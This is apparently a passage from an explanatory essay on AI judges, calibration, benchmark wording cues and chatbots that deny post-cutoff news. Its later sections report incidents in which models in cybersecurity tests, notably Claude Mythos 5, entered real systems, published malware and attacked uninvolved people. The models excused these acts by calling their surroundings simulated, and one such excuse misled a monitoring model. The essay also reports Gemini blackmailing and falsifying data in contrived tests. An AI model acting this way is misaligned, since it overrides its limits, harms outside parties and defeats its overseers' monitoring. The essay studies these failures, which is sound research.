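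Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for errors that cancel out like this in 12 language models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worst region of the data exceeded the overall error by at least six percentage points, and that region held 41% of the test items on average. An overall figure can therefore conceal large local errors, but the study doesn't show that these errors follow plausibility, because an algorithm found the regions and nobody sorted them by plausibility. Calibration can also vary by language. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the average gap between LLaMA3's confidence and its accuracy was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) explains a stricter standard, multicalibration,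 which requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within every group on a list, even where the groups overlap. That list should include plausible claims and surprising claims.

The Brier score measures calibration and informativeness together. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

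A lower Brier score is better, and answering "50%" to everything scores 0.25. The judge that said 70% for all 100 claims scores 0.21. If it had said 50% for the plausible claims and 90% for the surprising ones, it would have scored 0.17. Both sets of answers are calibrated overall, but the second gives different probabilities to claims that are true at different rates. A judge gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds, so developers have also tried the Brier score as a reward in training.

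Comparing raw Brier scores between groups can mislead. The judge that always said 70% scores 0.29 on the plausible claims and 0.13 on the surprising ones, so it seems much better on the surprising ones, though it is 20 points off in both groups. The surprising claims were more predictable because 90% of them were true. A judge that knew only the share of true claims in each group could score at best 0.25 and 0.09, and this judge's scores are both 0.04 worse. Cacioli points out that the Brier score does not break down into discriminability and threshold, so it can't replace d' and c.

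### Building a test

A test needs both true and false claims at each level of plausibility, so some otherwise careful datasets are unsuitable. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), for instance, counts a statement as plausible if it is factually true. That definition suits the paper's question about logic, but it doesn't allow for surprising truths or plausible errors.

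The number of statements in each cell also matters. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) turned four-option exam questions into statements, one true and three false per question, which gave 895 true statements and 2,685 false ones. A judge that rejected every statement would be right 75% of the time.

Researchers also need a measure of plausibility that does not depend on knowing which claims are true. There are three obvious candidates:

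- Human ratings. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) uses ratings in which people said how probable a described event was. These show what is plausible to people, who may be surprised by different things than the judge is.
- The probability of the text. This is cheap, but it measures typicality. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found that under certain conditions every model they tested did worse than chance at ranking unlikely events above impossible ones. The models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer".
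- The judge's own verdict before it has any evidence. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) includes a simple prompt of this kind, which presents a statement and asks whether it is true or false.

The judge's own verdict before it sees evidence fits the definition of plausibility best. For an old fact, however, this verdict may reflect memory of the answer, so the method suits new claims better. The method also becomes circular if researchers select the claims that the judge rejects and then report that it rejects them. To avoid this, they should sort the claims by this first verdict and measure H and F on the verdicts the judge gives after seeing evidence.

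Each true claim should have a false version that differs from it as little as possible. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) made small changes to 500 factual sentences, such as altering the word order that a sentence attributes to the Tobati language. The two versions should also be equally plausible. For example, "Mercury is on average the nearest planet to Neptune" is true and surprising. Replacing Mercury with Mars makes a suitable false version because it sounds about as odd. If Uranus replaces Mercury instead, the false version sounds right, and a judge could reject the truth and accept the falsehood on plausibility alone.

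Another way to match claims is to keep the wording and change the circumstances. Dong and colleagues ask whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, and ask the same about an industrial dehumidifier. Each tool suits only one of the rooms, so a model that always gives the same answer about humidifiers gets half of those questions wrong. For factual claims, the equivalent would be to show the judge the same report of a resignation with strong evidence in one trial and weak evidence in another. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) isolates a different influence by changing only the explanations attached to the answers.

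Events after the training cutoff are the best source of surprising truths, because the judge cannot have memorised them. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 40 true and 240 false claims of similar length about such events. They also asked the model what it knew about each claim. Answering in the role of various US adults on a seven-point scale, it rated true claims 1.27 points above false ones where it reported general knowledge of the topic, but only 0.28 points above where it reported no reliable factual basis. Background knowledge can therefore still help a judge assess claims about events after its cutoff. Another model wrote all the false claims, so their style may have helped to give them away. The sample of true claims is also small; a hit rate of 60% measured on 40 claims has a margin of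 error of about 15 points.

Such tests age quickly, since the next model's training data will include reports of the events. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a benchmark rebuilt from fresh news every month. The first edition has 4,392 claims about 737 events from November 2025, and each claim is judged on the evidence available three days before the headline, on the day, and three days after. Human reviewers marked 3,698 of the claims "ambiguous" on the earliest evidence and only 1,489 on the latest, so for many claims a judge gets credit for answering "ambiguous" at first but loses it for giving the same answer once the later evidence is in. The benchmark also swaps real names for invented ones. If that alone changes a model's verdict, the model was probably relying on training data about the person.

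The form of the question can affect a judge's measured accuracy as much as the claims do. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports that a model shown a single article about events after its cutoff could not tell fabricated news from genuine news. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, it picked the right one in 94% of cases, against 20% for guessing. The model can choose by comparing the passages, without a threshold for calling any one of them fabricated, so this format can reveal an ability to tell them apart that yes-or-no answers hide. The task is also easier because the model knows there is exactly one fabrication and can look for the odd one out.

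A model may also favour one of the words in a yes-or-no question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" in English whether it meant agreement or disagreement. Researchers can detect this by asking both "Is this claim true?" and "Is this claim false?". Dong and colleagues ran an equivalent check on 16 models. In four of them, most of the apparent strictness came from a preference for the word "No". The other twelve remained strict after the correction for this preference.

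### Wording cues and TruthfulQA

Wording can reveal which answers are correct, even when a benchmark pairs them carefully. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, examined the newer version of TruthfulQA, the 2021 benchmark of common misconceptions. This version pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer to each question. They trained a simple statistical classifier on six features of the answers: the number of negative words, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words, answer length, average word length and variety of vocabulary. The classifier never saw the questions and had no knowledge of the world, but it still labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%, with an AUC of 0.715.

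Negation was the most useful cue. The questions are about misconceptions, so the correct answer is often some form of "No, that doesn't happen", and Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is often the natural one. This is still a serious flaw for measuring judges, because a judge that leans towards denial gets credit for truthfulness.

Some other benchmarks leak more. On HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with invented ones, the same six features gave an AUC of 0.973, largely because the invented answers were much longer, averaging 11.2 words against 2.3. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark, the AUC was 0.821. On the question-answering sets BoolQ and PIQA, the AUC was close to chance, at 0.525 and 0.509, so the problem is avoidable.

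Namjoo and colleagues then removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most reinforced these cues. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy on them fell to 52.2%. To test whether the cues affect more capable systems, they wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and length typical of TruthfulQA's true answers. They trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, using either the full benchmark or the cleaned one. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the new pairs was 26.7% after training on the full benchmark and 45.0% after training on the cleaned one. Cleaning significantly improved accuracy on the new pairs for five of the nine models, but made no significant difference on naturally worded pairs for any of them. The experiment shows that a system trained on the benchmark can learn the cues, but not how far an ordinary AI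 judge relies on them. The audit also covers only six features of English answers, so a set that passes it may contain other cues that reveal the true answer.

TruthfulQA has other limits as a test of judgment. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) describes the original as 817 questions in 38 categories, written to elicit false beliefs that some people hold. One question is whether tap water is safe to drink, and the correct answer is that it depends on where you are. The benchmark tests whether a model accepts plausible errors, but it was not designed to test whether a model rejects surprising truths. Its questions are also fixed and date from 2021, so they cannot test claims about this year's news. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adds that the questions have appeared in training data, so newer models may have learned the answers, and that some reference answers are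 wrong.

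## Chatbots that deny events after their training cutoff

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about an event that happened after its training cutoff, and the chatbot answers without searching the web. It has three honest-sounding answers available, and each asserts something different:

- "I do not know whether this happened." This is a statement about the chatbot's own information, and it is true.
- "As of my cutoff, this had not happened." This is a statement about the world up to a certain date. It is true as well, though a hurried reader may take it for a denial.
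- "This did not happen." This is a statement about the world up to the present, and it is false.

A flat denial is a factual error, and so is an answer qualified by a date if the date is wrong or vague. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked when the boxer George Foreman died and answers that he "is still alive as of 2025". Foreman died on 21 March 2025, so the answer is true only for the first eleven weeks of that year. The paper adds that an AI judge may score such an answer highly because it sounds reasonable.

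### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in *Columbia Journalism Review*, quotes two of the replies. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and said the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that no credible reporting or official records supported the question's premise. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, according to *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* (Marcus, 2026).

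Both denials came with explanations of why the user might think otherwise. ChatGPT's explanations were "sensational headlines", "social media misinformation" and a confusion of sanctions or rhetoric with military action. Perplexity's were misinformation or "hypothetical scenarios". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls ChatGPT's explanations complete fabrication. That seems a little strong, since headlines do mislead people and anyone who doubts a report needs some idea of how it could exist if it were false. But ChatGPT's answer included no evidence for them, and they would fit a true report as well as a false one. The Tow Center worries that such answers will persuade users that somebody has manipulated them.

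The Tow Center also grants that Perplexity's reply was technically accurate, because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". This is too generous, because the date applies only to that statement. The reply also denied, with no date attached, that any US invasion had led to Maduro's capture.

The capture looked improbable based on ChatGPT's training data alone. But the version WIRED used had a training cutoff in September 2024, more than fifteen months before the capture, so there was equally good reason to expect that its data lacked some astonishing news. The answer "I have no record of this, and it would be very surprising" would have been both true and useful.

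### Expected behaviour or product defect?

WIRED described the wrong answers as "expected behavior" for models whose training data end at a cutoff. The Tow Center disagrees, arguing that if the cutoff were the real limit, ChatGPT would have kept giving outdated answers. But when the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concludes that the product had been inconsistent about when to search.

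A single repeat is weak evidence of inconsistency, because the Tow Center may have tested ChatGPT after OpenAI fixed the problem. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about WIRED's test and found that OpenAI had apparently fixed it by then. Another test suggests that any fix was incomplete. In Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), published on 5 January, a journalist describes putting the same questions to four chatbots. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. ChatGPT drew on news reports but treated them as speculative, and when answering a later question it called the event fictitious.

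In the same conversation, ChatGPT stated that Donald Trump was not the sitting US president. Republic World says the model was GPT-5.2, with training data up to 31 August 2025. Trump had taken office seven months earlier, so the cutoff can't explain the error unless ChatGPT had passed the question to an older model. Perplexity first denied the capture, then confirmed it. On the whole, this evidence fits the Tow Center's explanation better than WIRED's.

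Chatbots that can search the web don't do so for every question, because a live search takes computing power and delays the answer. An automated routing system determines whether to search based on the question's wording and context. The companies do not disclose how this works, and the Tow Center points out that the system may skip a search when the training data are insufficient.

Chatbots may be especially likely to deny astonishing events. A model with no record of an event can mistake a question about why it happened for fiction or for a question with a false premise, and neither seems to call for a search of today's news. Something similar may have happened at Perplexity, whose spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that something in the wording or context led the system to spend less computing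 power on the answer. Dwyer's statement doesn't establish whether the system did so because the wording sounded wrong or for a reason that has little to do with plausibility, such as an unusual pattern of use.

WIRED and the Tow Center partly explain different things. The cutoff explains why the model had no memory of the capture, and the missing search explains why nothing corrected it. Neither explains why the model answered with such certainty when it had no information either way, since a chatbot can say it doesn't know even if it fails to search.

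The Tow Center has the better case about who is responsible. OpenAI promises in its marketing that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", and Perplexity advertises content from the web "in real time". A product that fails to search when asked a plain question about current events doesn't work as its maker describes. WIRED advises users to remember that chatbots are likely to be stuck in the past, but this leaves users to allow for a routing decision they can't see.

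### Denials before and after

Chatbots had denied major news before. In July 2024, for example, Meta's AI assistant told some users that the attempt to assassinate Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania had not happened.

Denials continued after the Maduro case. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 on 6 January why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received that prize. ChatGPT replied that she had not received it and had instead won the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize, which people often loosely call a peace prize. Machado has won both, the Sakharov Prize in 2024 and the Nobel in 2025, and ChatGPT used the first to explain away the second. When Earp pasted in a sentence from the *New York Times* that mentioned the Nobel, ChatGPT replied that the newspaper was wrong.

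*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a conversation from April 2026 in which ChatGPT still placed Maduro in Caracas three months after his capture. Its main argument was that his capture "would leave a massive, undeniable trail across global reporting", and that no such trail existed. It listed emergency UN sessions and ruptured embassies among the consequences that had supposedly not occurred.

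The capture did leave such a trail, but the training data ended before it happened, so the absence of a trail there was no evidence either way. This mistaken argument sounds more persuasive for bigger events, because they should leave bigger trails.

The blogger had similar trouble with ChatGPT over the mayor of New York, Zohran Mamdani, who took office on 1 January 2026. On 22 May ChatGPT conceded that it had denied this "too categorically", but it would not confirm it. This was an improvement, though a search would have settled the matter. A second blogger, abewontbesilent, reports in *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out* that ChatGPT insisted in April that the mayor was still Eric Adams.

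These are anecdotes, and people are more likely to write about a chatbot's errors than its correct answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, provides more systematic evidence. From February it asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims it was checking, and in August it reported 39 major errors from the first five months. In nearly all of them, a model accepted something false. Several models, for instance, accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real. In the one clear denial of a post-cutoff fact, Grok corrected an earlier mistake about Mamdani and then added that he was not the mayor of New York.

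This doesn't show that denials are rare. Full Fact was mostly checking claims that turned out to be false, so the chatbots had few chances to reject a true one. It also tested the models through the companies' developer interfaces, which OpenAI objected is not the typical consumer experience. That matters for denials in particular, because the consumer apps may use different criteria for when to search. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date.

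Chatbots can also defend wrong answers that have nothing to do with a training cutoff. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, describes a viral video from September in which ChatGPT miscounts the letter "e" in a word and then defends its count. A more recent cutoff would therefore prevent some false claims about news, but it would not necessarily stop a chatbot from defending its errors.

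### How well chatbots answer questions about the day's news

The largest test of chatbots on fresh news had more favourable results. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected articles each day from 9 to 22 February 2026 from six regional BBC News services, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day, a language model wrote 25 questions from each service's articles. The questions asked about specific details, such as a figure or a place, and each had five possible answers. The researchers put the resulting 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search enabled.

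They also ran a smaller test with English questions that contained a false detail. One question credited a figure to the Heritage Foundation when it came from another organisation. In this test, the chatbot had a sixth option, "insufficient information to answer", and the researchers checked separately whether its reasoning identified the false detail.

| Chatbot | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, questions with a false detail | False details noticed |
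|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

Marcus argues that "pure" language models, those without tools such as search, are inevitably stuck in the past. With search, most of these systems could handle ordinary questions about news that was a few hours old. When the researchers disabled search for the questions from the US and Canada service, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. Even these lower scores are well above the 20% that guessing would give, because a model can often work out a likely answer from what it learned in training about the people and places involved.

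The multiple-choice format also raised accuracy. On one day in April, the researchers asked questions with and without the answer options, and accuracy dropped from about 87% to about 71% without them.

Suzgun and colleagues had three AI judges sort all 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it had found a different source on the same topic with different details. Some errors in the second group are plausible. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, describes a question based on a BBC Hindi article, which reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. One chatbot found an English-language site with the more widely circulated figure of 10–12%, and answered 10%. Every chatbot was least accurate in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared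 with 89% to 91% in the other languages.

Errors like the denial of Maduro's capture were much less common. In 8% of the errors, or about 1% of all answers, the chatbot overrode what it found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. In 2% of the errors, it confused dates or reported outdated information. These shares are approximate because all three judges agreed on only 55% of the errors.

The audit also gave the chatbots little opportunity to deny anything. Each question began by stating the date, and both the question and its five answer options assumed that the event had happened. WIRED's experience suggests that the danger is greatest when a chatbot has to decide whether a question concerns news. The audit therefore shows that these systems can usually find out what happened today, but it didn't measure how often they fail to look.

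GPT-5 showed the opposite weakness on the questions with false details, accepting the false detail 64% of the time. This was in the month after ChatGPT had been denying a true event, the capture of a president. That event was startling, whereas the false details were small and believable, so we would expect both errors from a judge that relies on plausibility. The comparison is loose because the questions, the settings and probably the exact models differed. But it suggests that training chatbots to take the user's word for things would replace one error with the other.

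### Admitting ignorance without search

When a chatbot doesn't search, its response depends largely on whether the underlying model answers "I don't know" when it should, and models differ enormously in this. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. They checked the questions by hand and kept the 1,713 they judged nobody could have reliably answered in advance. They wanted questions like who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They instructed each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it did not know. The model that had drafted the questions also scored the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer. The researchers then used a statistical method to find the dates at which each tested model's scores dropped.

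After the last such drop, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o declined to answer 99% of the questions, while Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% and Grok 4 declined 77%. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b declined 32%, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B only 13%. All six had been given the same instruction not to speculate. A model that doesn't decline usually invents an answer, such as a wrong name or date, and only sometimes denies the event, so these figures don't measure how often models deny events. They do show that a model's cutoff alone doesn't determine how it responds to later events. Refusals may also be less frequent in ordinary use, without that instruction.

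Models are also unreliable about when their knowledge ends, which undermines the answer "as of my cutoff, this had not happened". gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, but OpenAI gives July 2024, and the model's scores dropped in September 2023.

The boundary may not be sharp, either. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. It declined to answer nearly half the questions about the middle period, which lies entirely before Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. So when this model had no memory of an event in 2024, it had less reason to doubt the event than its official cutoff would suggest.

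## Models that take the real present for fiction or a test

A chatbot that denied the capture of Maduro was rejecting a claim about the world. A model can also understand a true report but treat it as part of a novel, a satire, a simulation or a trick. It may then summarise the report correctly and reason about its consequences, as a person might discuss the plot of a film.

Mistaking real events for fiction or a test is harder to correct than denying that they happened, because further reports hardly count against the belief that all the reports are staged. It is also more dangerous when the model can act, since a model that thinks the people around it are fictional may see no harm in hurting them.

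A model that suspects it is being tested is often right, because developers train and test models largely in artificial settings. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) quotes the model's reasoning, the text it writes before acting, from several safety tests. In one, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the task was probably a test of whether it would modify its own settings. The suspicion becomes an error when the model keeps it despite evidence that the situation is real.

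### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release, and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. In Karpathy's account, reproduced in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model kept inventing reasons why this must be a trick or an elaborate joke. It labelled the articles and images he showed it AI-generated. It also labelled real Wikipedia entries fake and listed the "dead giveaways" in thumbnails from an image search.

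Karpathy then realised that the model's search tool was off. With the tool on, Gemini looked up the headlines itself and conceded. BusinessGhana reports that the headlines included Warren Buffett's investment in Google's parent company and a delay to the game Grand Theft Auto VI, and that Gemini apologised for "gaslighting" Karpathy.

Some of this caution was reasonable, since a user can forge an article more easily than a search result. The "dead giveaways" are harder to excuse. The images were real, so Gemini had first decided they were fake and then found signs of forgery to match.

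The model's larger mistake was to treat the date as surprising. Its training data ended in 2024, according to BusinessGhana, so it should have expected the year to be 2025 or later before Karpathy showed it anything. Karpathy thought this early version might also have had an outdated system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

Even with real search results, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in early 2026 still sometimes treated them as an alternate reality, although its answers were mostly reasonable. Grading only the answers would not reveal this problem. It could matter when a user asks whether it is safe to travel, for example, because the right answer depends on whether the reported events are real.

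### Claude models that broke into real systems

In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find secret information hidden on another machine. The instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access, and some of the systems they reached were real.

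Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the model recognised early in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". The model then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged.

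A date some months after a model's training cutoff is not evidence that the model is in a simulation. Every real use of a model takes place after its training data end, whereas the designer of a simulation can choose any date. Such a date is therefore at least as likely in reality as in a simulation.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which tested whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, or about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

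This comparison is a little unfair to the original run, because the fresh copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction was good evidence at the start, but configuration errors happen, and most of what the model saw afterward pointed to one.

### A false belief or an excuse?

Anthropic changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in what the models were disposed to do). It said the misleading setup had led the models, "arguably reasonably", to take real systems for simulations. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards whatever justified carrying on. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

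The best support for the new judgment comes from replays of the Mythos 5 run. If a false belief had been driving the attack, evidence against that belief should have made the model less likely to go ahead. The researchers restarted the model just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an outright statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

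The model also gave inconsistent estimates of the risk. When the researchers interrupted a replay and asked, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less, without any new evidence. Even the lower estimate may be too high to justify continuing. If attacking a real system is 100 times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise, the model should stop whenever the chance that the system is real exceeds 1 in 101 (about 1%), which a 2% chance does.

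Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, these tools described something real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because their output can be made up.

The other incidents show that failing to recognise real systems was only part of the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. In replays, further signs that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate at which the model acted against the site from about 69% to 23%. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its environment simulated, but still treated another organisation's machines as part of the exercise.

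An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and later recognised a real company and stopped. Anthropic first presented this as encouraging. But when Anthropic replayed the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

In a separate incident in July at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Mythos 5 targeted real people who had nothing to do with the exercise and called them "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that one target was a real, uninvolved person. After about four such edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise.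 But it continued the attack in every replay, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

It often used bad arguments to conclude that the person was simulated. For example, it inferred that the person was an AI because their project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though people who use such assistants have these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured that conclusion. If the model had been honestly confused, it would presumably have made some errors in the other direction. Other models made such arguments less often, but six of the seven tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

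The excuse also misled an AI judge. Anthropic gave the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident to one of its monitors, a model that reviews other models' work for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the transcript's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

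### Possible causes

Pressure to finish an impossible task is the explanation with the most direct evidence, at least for the research model. Its assigned target had shut down partway through the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the run with an instruction allowing the model to end a broken task without penalty, the model stopped every time within four turns of finding the target gone. Without an acceptable way to stop, a model can keep going if it believes the next system it finds is part of the exercise. This pressure can't explain Gemini's argument with Karpathy, because Gemini had no task to finish.

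Training on staged tasks is a plausible reason that models mistake real situations for fiction or tests, and it has some indirect support. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that its models may therefore lean towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model correctly judged that the setting was simulated and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

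A general tendency to suspect a test would fit this explanation. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told they were dealing with real users still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55%. They were right to suspect this, since they were in an experiment. The result shows that telling models the users are real does little to remove the suspicion, but it does not show where the suspicion comes from.

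Outdated expectations about the date appear explicitly in the models' reasoning. Gemini disputed the year with Karpathy, and Mythos 5 cited the year 2026 as proof that its situation was staged. In one of Anthropic's later simulated tests, a model argued that the real year was 2025, so the 2026 dates around it must be fake. We can't tell from this evidence whether the date caused the conclusion or served as an excuse for it. The date was probably a cause for Gemini, since the dispute was entirely about the date and a search ended it. It seems more likely to have been an excuse for Mythos 5, because the model carried on even when it admitted that the system might be real.

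The most speculative explanation involves defences against prompt injection, in which attackers hide commands in a web page or document in the hope that a model will obey them. Google says its safeguards help Gemini 3 Pro resist such attacks. A model that learns to distrust instructions in documents might also come to distrust the information in them. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing how a model responds to true but surprising news with and without the defences.

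### Does suspecting a test make a model behave better?

According to a familiar argument, false suspicion does little harm. A model that thinks it is being tested will expect its developers to punish bad behaviour, so it will behave well, even if it is actually in ordinary use. On this view, the problem is that tests overstate how safely the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

Some evidence supports the argument. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made unsafe attempts 24% of the time when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, compared with 39% otherwise. The other two open-weight models showed the same pattern. Suspicion may not have caused the caution, because an obviously dangerous task might prompt both. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly think that Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, may behave better partly because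 it suspects that its alignment is being tested.

But the argument assumes that the model interprets the test as a measure of its good behaviour. Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that Gemini often does not. Its researchers gave Gemini three kinds of contrived situation, in which it could falsify records to meet a target, cheat at guessing a secret number, or blackmail an executive who was about to delete it. A second model then read Gemini's reasoning to determine how it had interpreted each situation.

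Gemini took fewer unethical actions than usual when it treated the situation as a trap or a safety test, and more when it treated it as a puzzle or a simulation. In the blackmail case, for example, it sometimes reasoned that the details formed a classic puzzle whose solution was blackmail. Overall, its rate of unethical behaviour was hardly lower when it clearly recognised that a situation was contrived.

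Models sometimes misbehaved even when they suspected a safety test. In one case Gemini identified "a classic AI ethics test", admired it as a clever puzzle, and then manipulated the data anyway. *SayDo* describes a model that suspected it should refuse to pour a liquid, but decided that the evaluation probably called for pouring it, and did so.

Google DeepMind says its results don't show that these beliefs caused the behaviour. It doubts that the puzzle talk is just an excuse, since most such tests grade what a model does, so an excuse wouldn't improve its grade. That is a good reply to the idea that Gemini was trying to fool researchers. It is weaker against the kind of bias Anthropic describes, in which the excuse works even if nobody else reads it, because it helps the model overcome its own objection.

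It is hard to say how often models mistake ordinary use for a test. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), most of the cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mistook real use for a test involved people informally trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments. These mistakes are understandable, and a person trying out a model is in a sense testing it. But the observation is anecdotal and concerns ordinary chatbot use, not long tasks in which a model acts on other people's systems.

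Researchers disagree about how to treat bad behaviour in a setting that a model correctly calls fake. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models recognise such settings, notes that this awareness can distort test results in either direction. Google DeepMind advises researchers to rule out role-play and puzzle-solving before concluding that a model is unethical from its behaviour in a fictional test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault anyway.

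Järviniemi and colleagues have the stronger argument when the question is whether a model is safe to release. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did this only after saying, correctly, that the environment was fake. But Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was fake, so a model's harmlessness can't depend on its always knowing whether its environment is real.

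## When evidence contradicts what the model remembers

An AI judge that grades answers against an answer key only has to check whether the two match, so it needs little knowledge of the subject. But many judges reject an answer that matches the key when they learned a different one in training.

### Judges that overrule the answer key

In January 2026, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, reported an experiment in which they gave judges false keys on purpose. It had four steps:

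1. They took about 3,450 questions from four sets: NaturalQuestions (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about more and less famous subjects), SciQ (science exam questions) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds).
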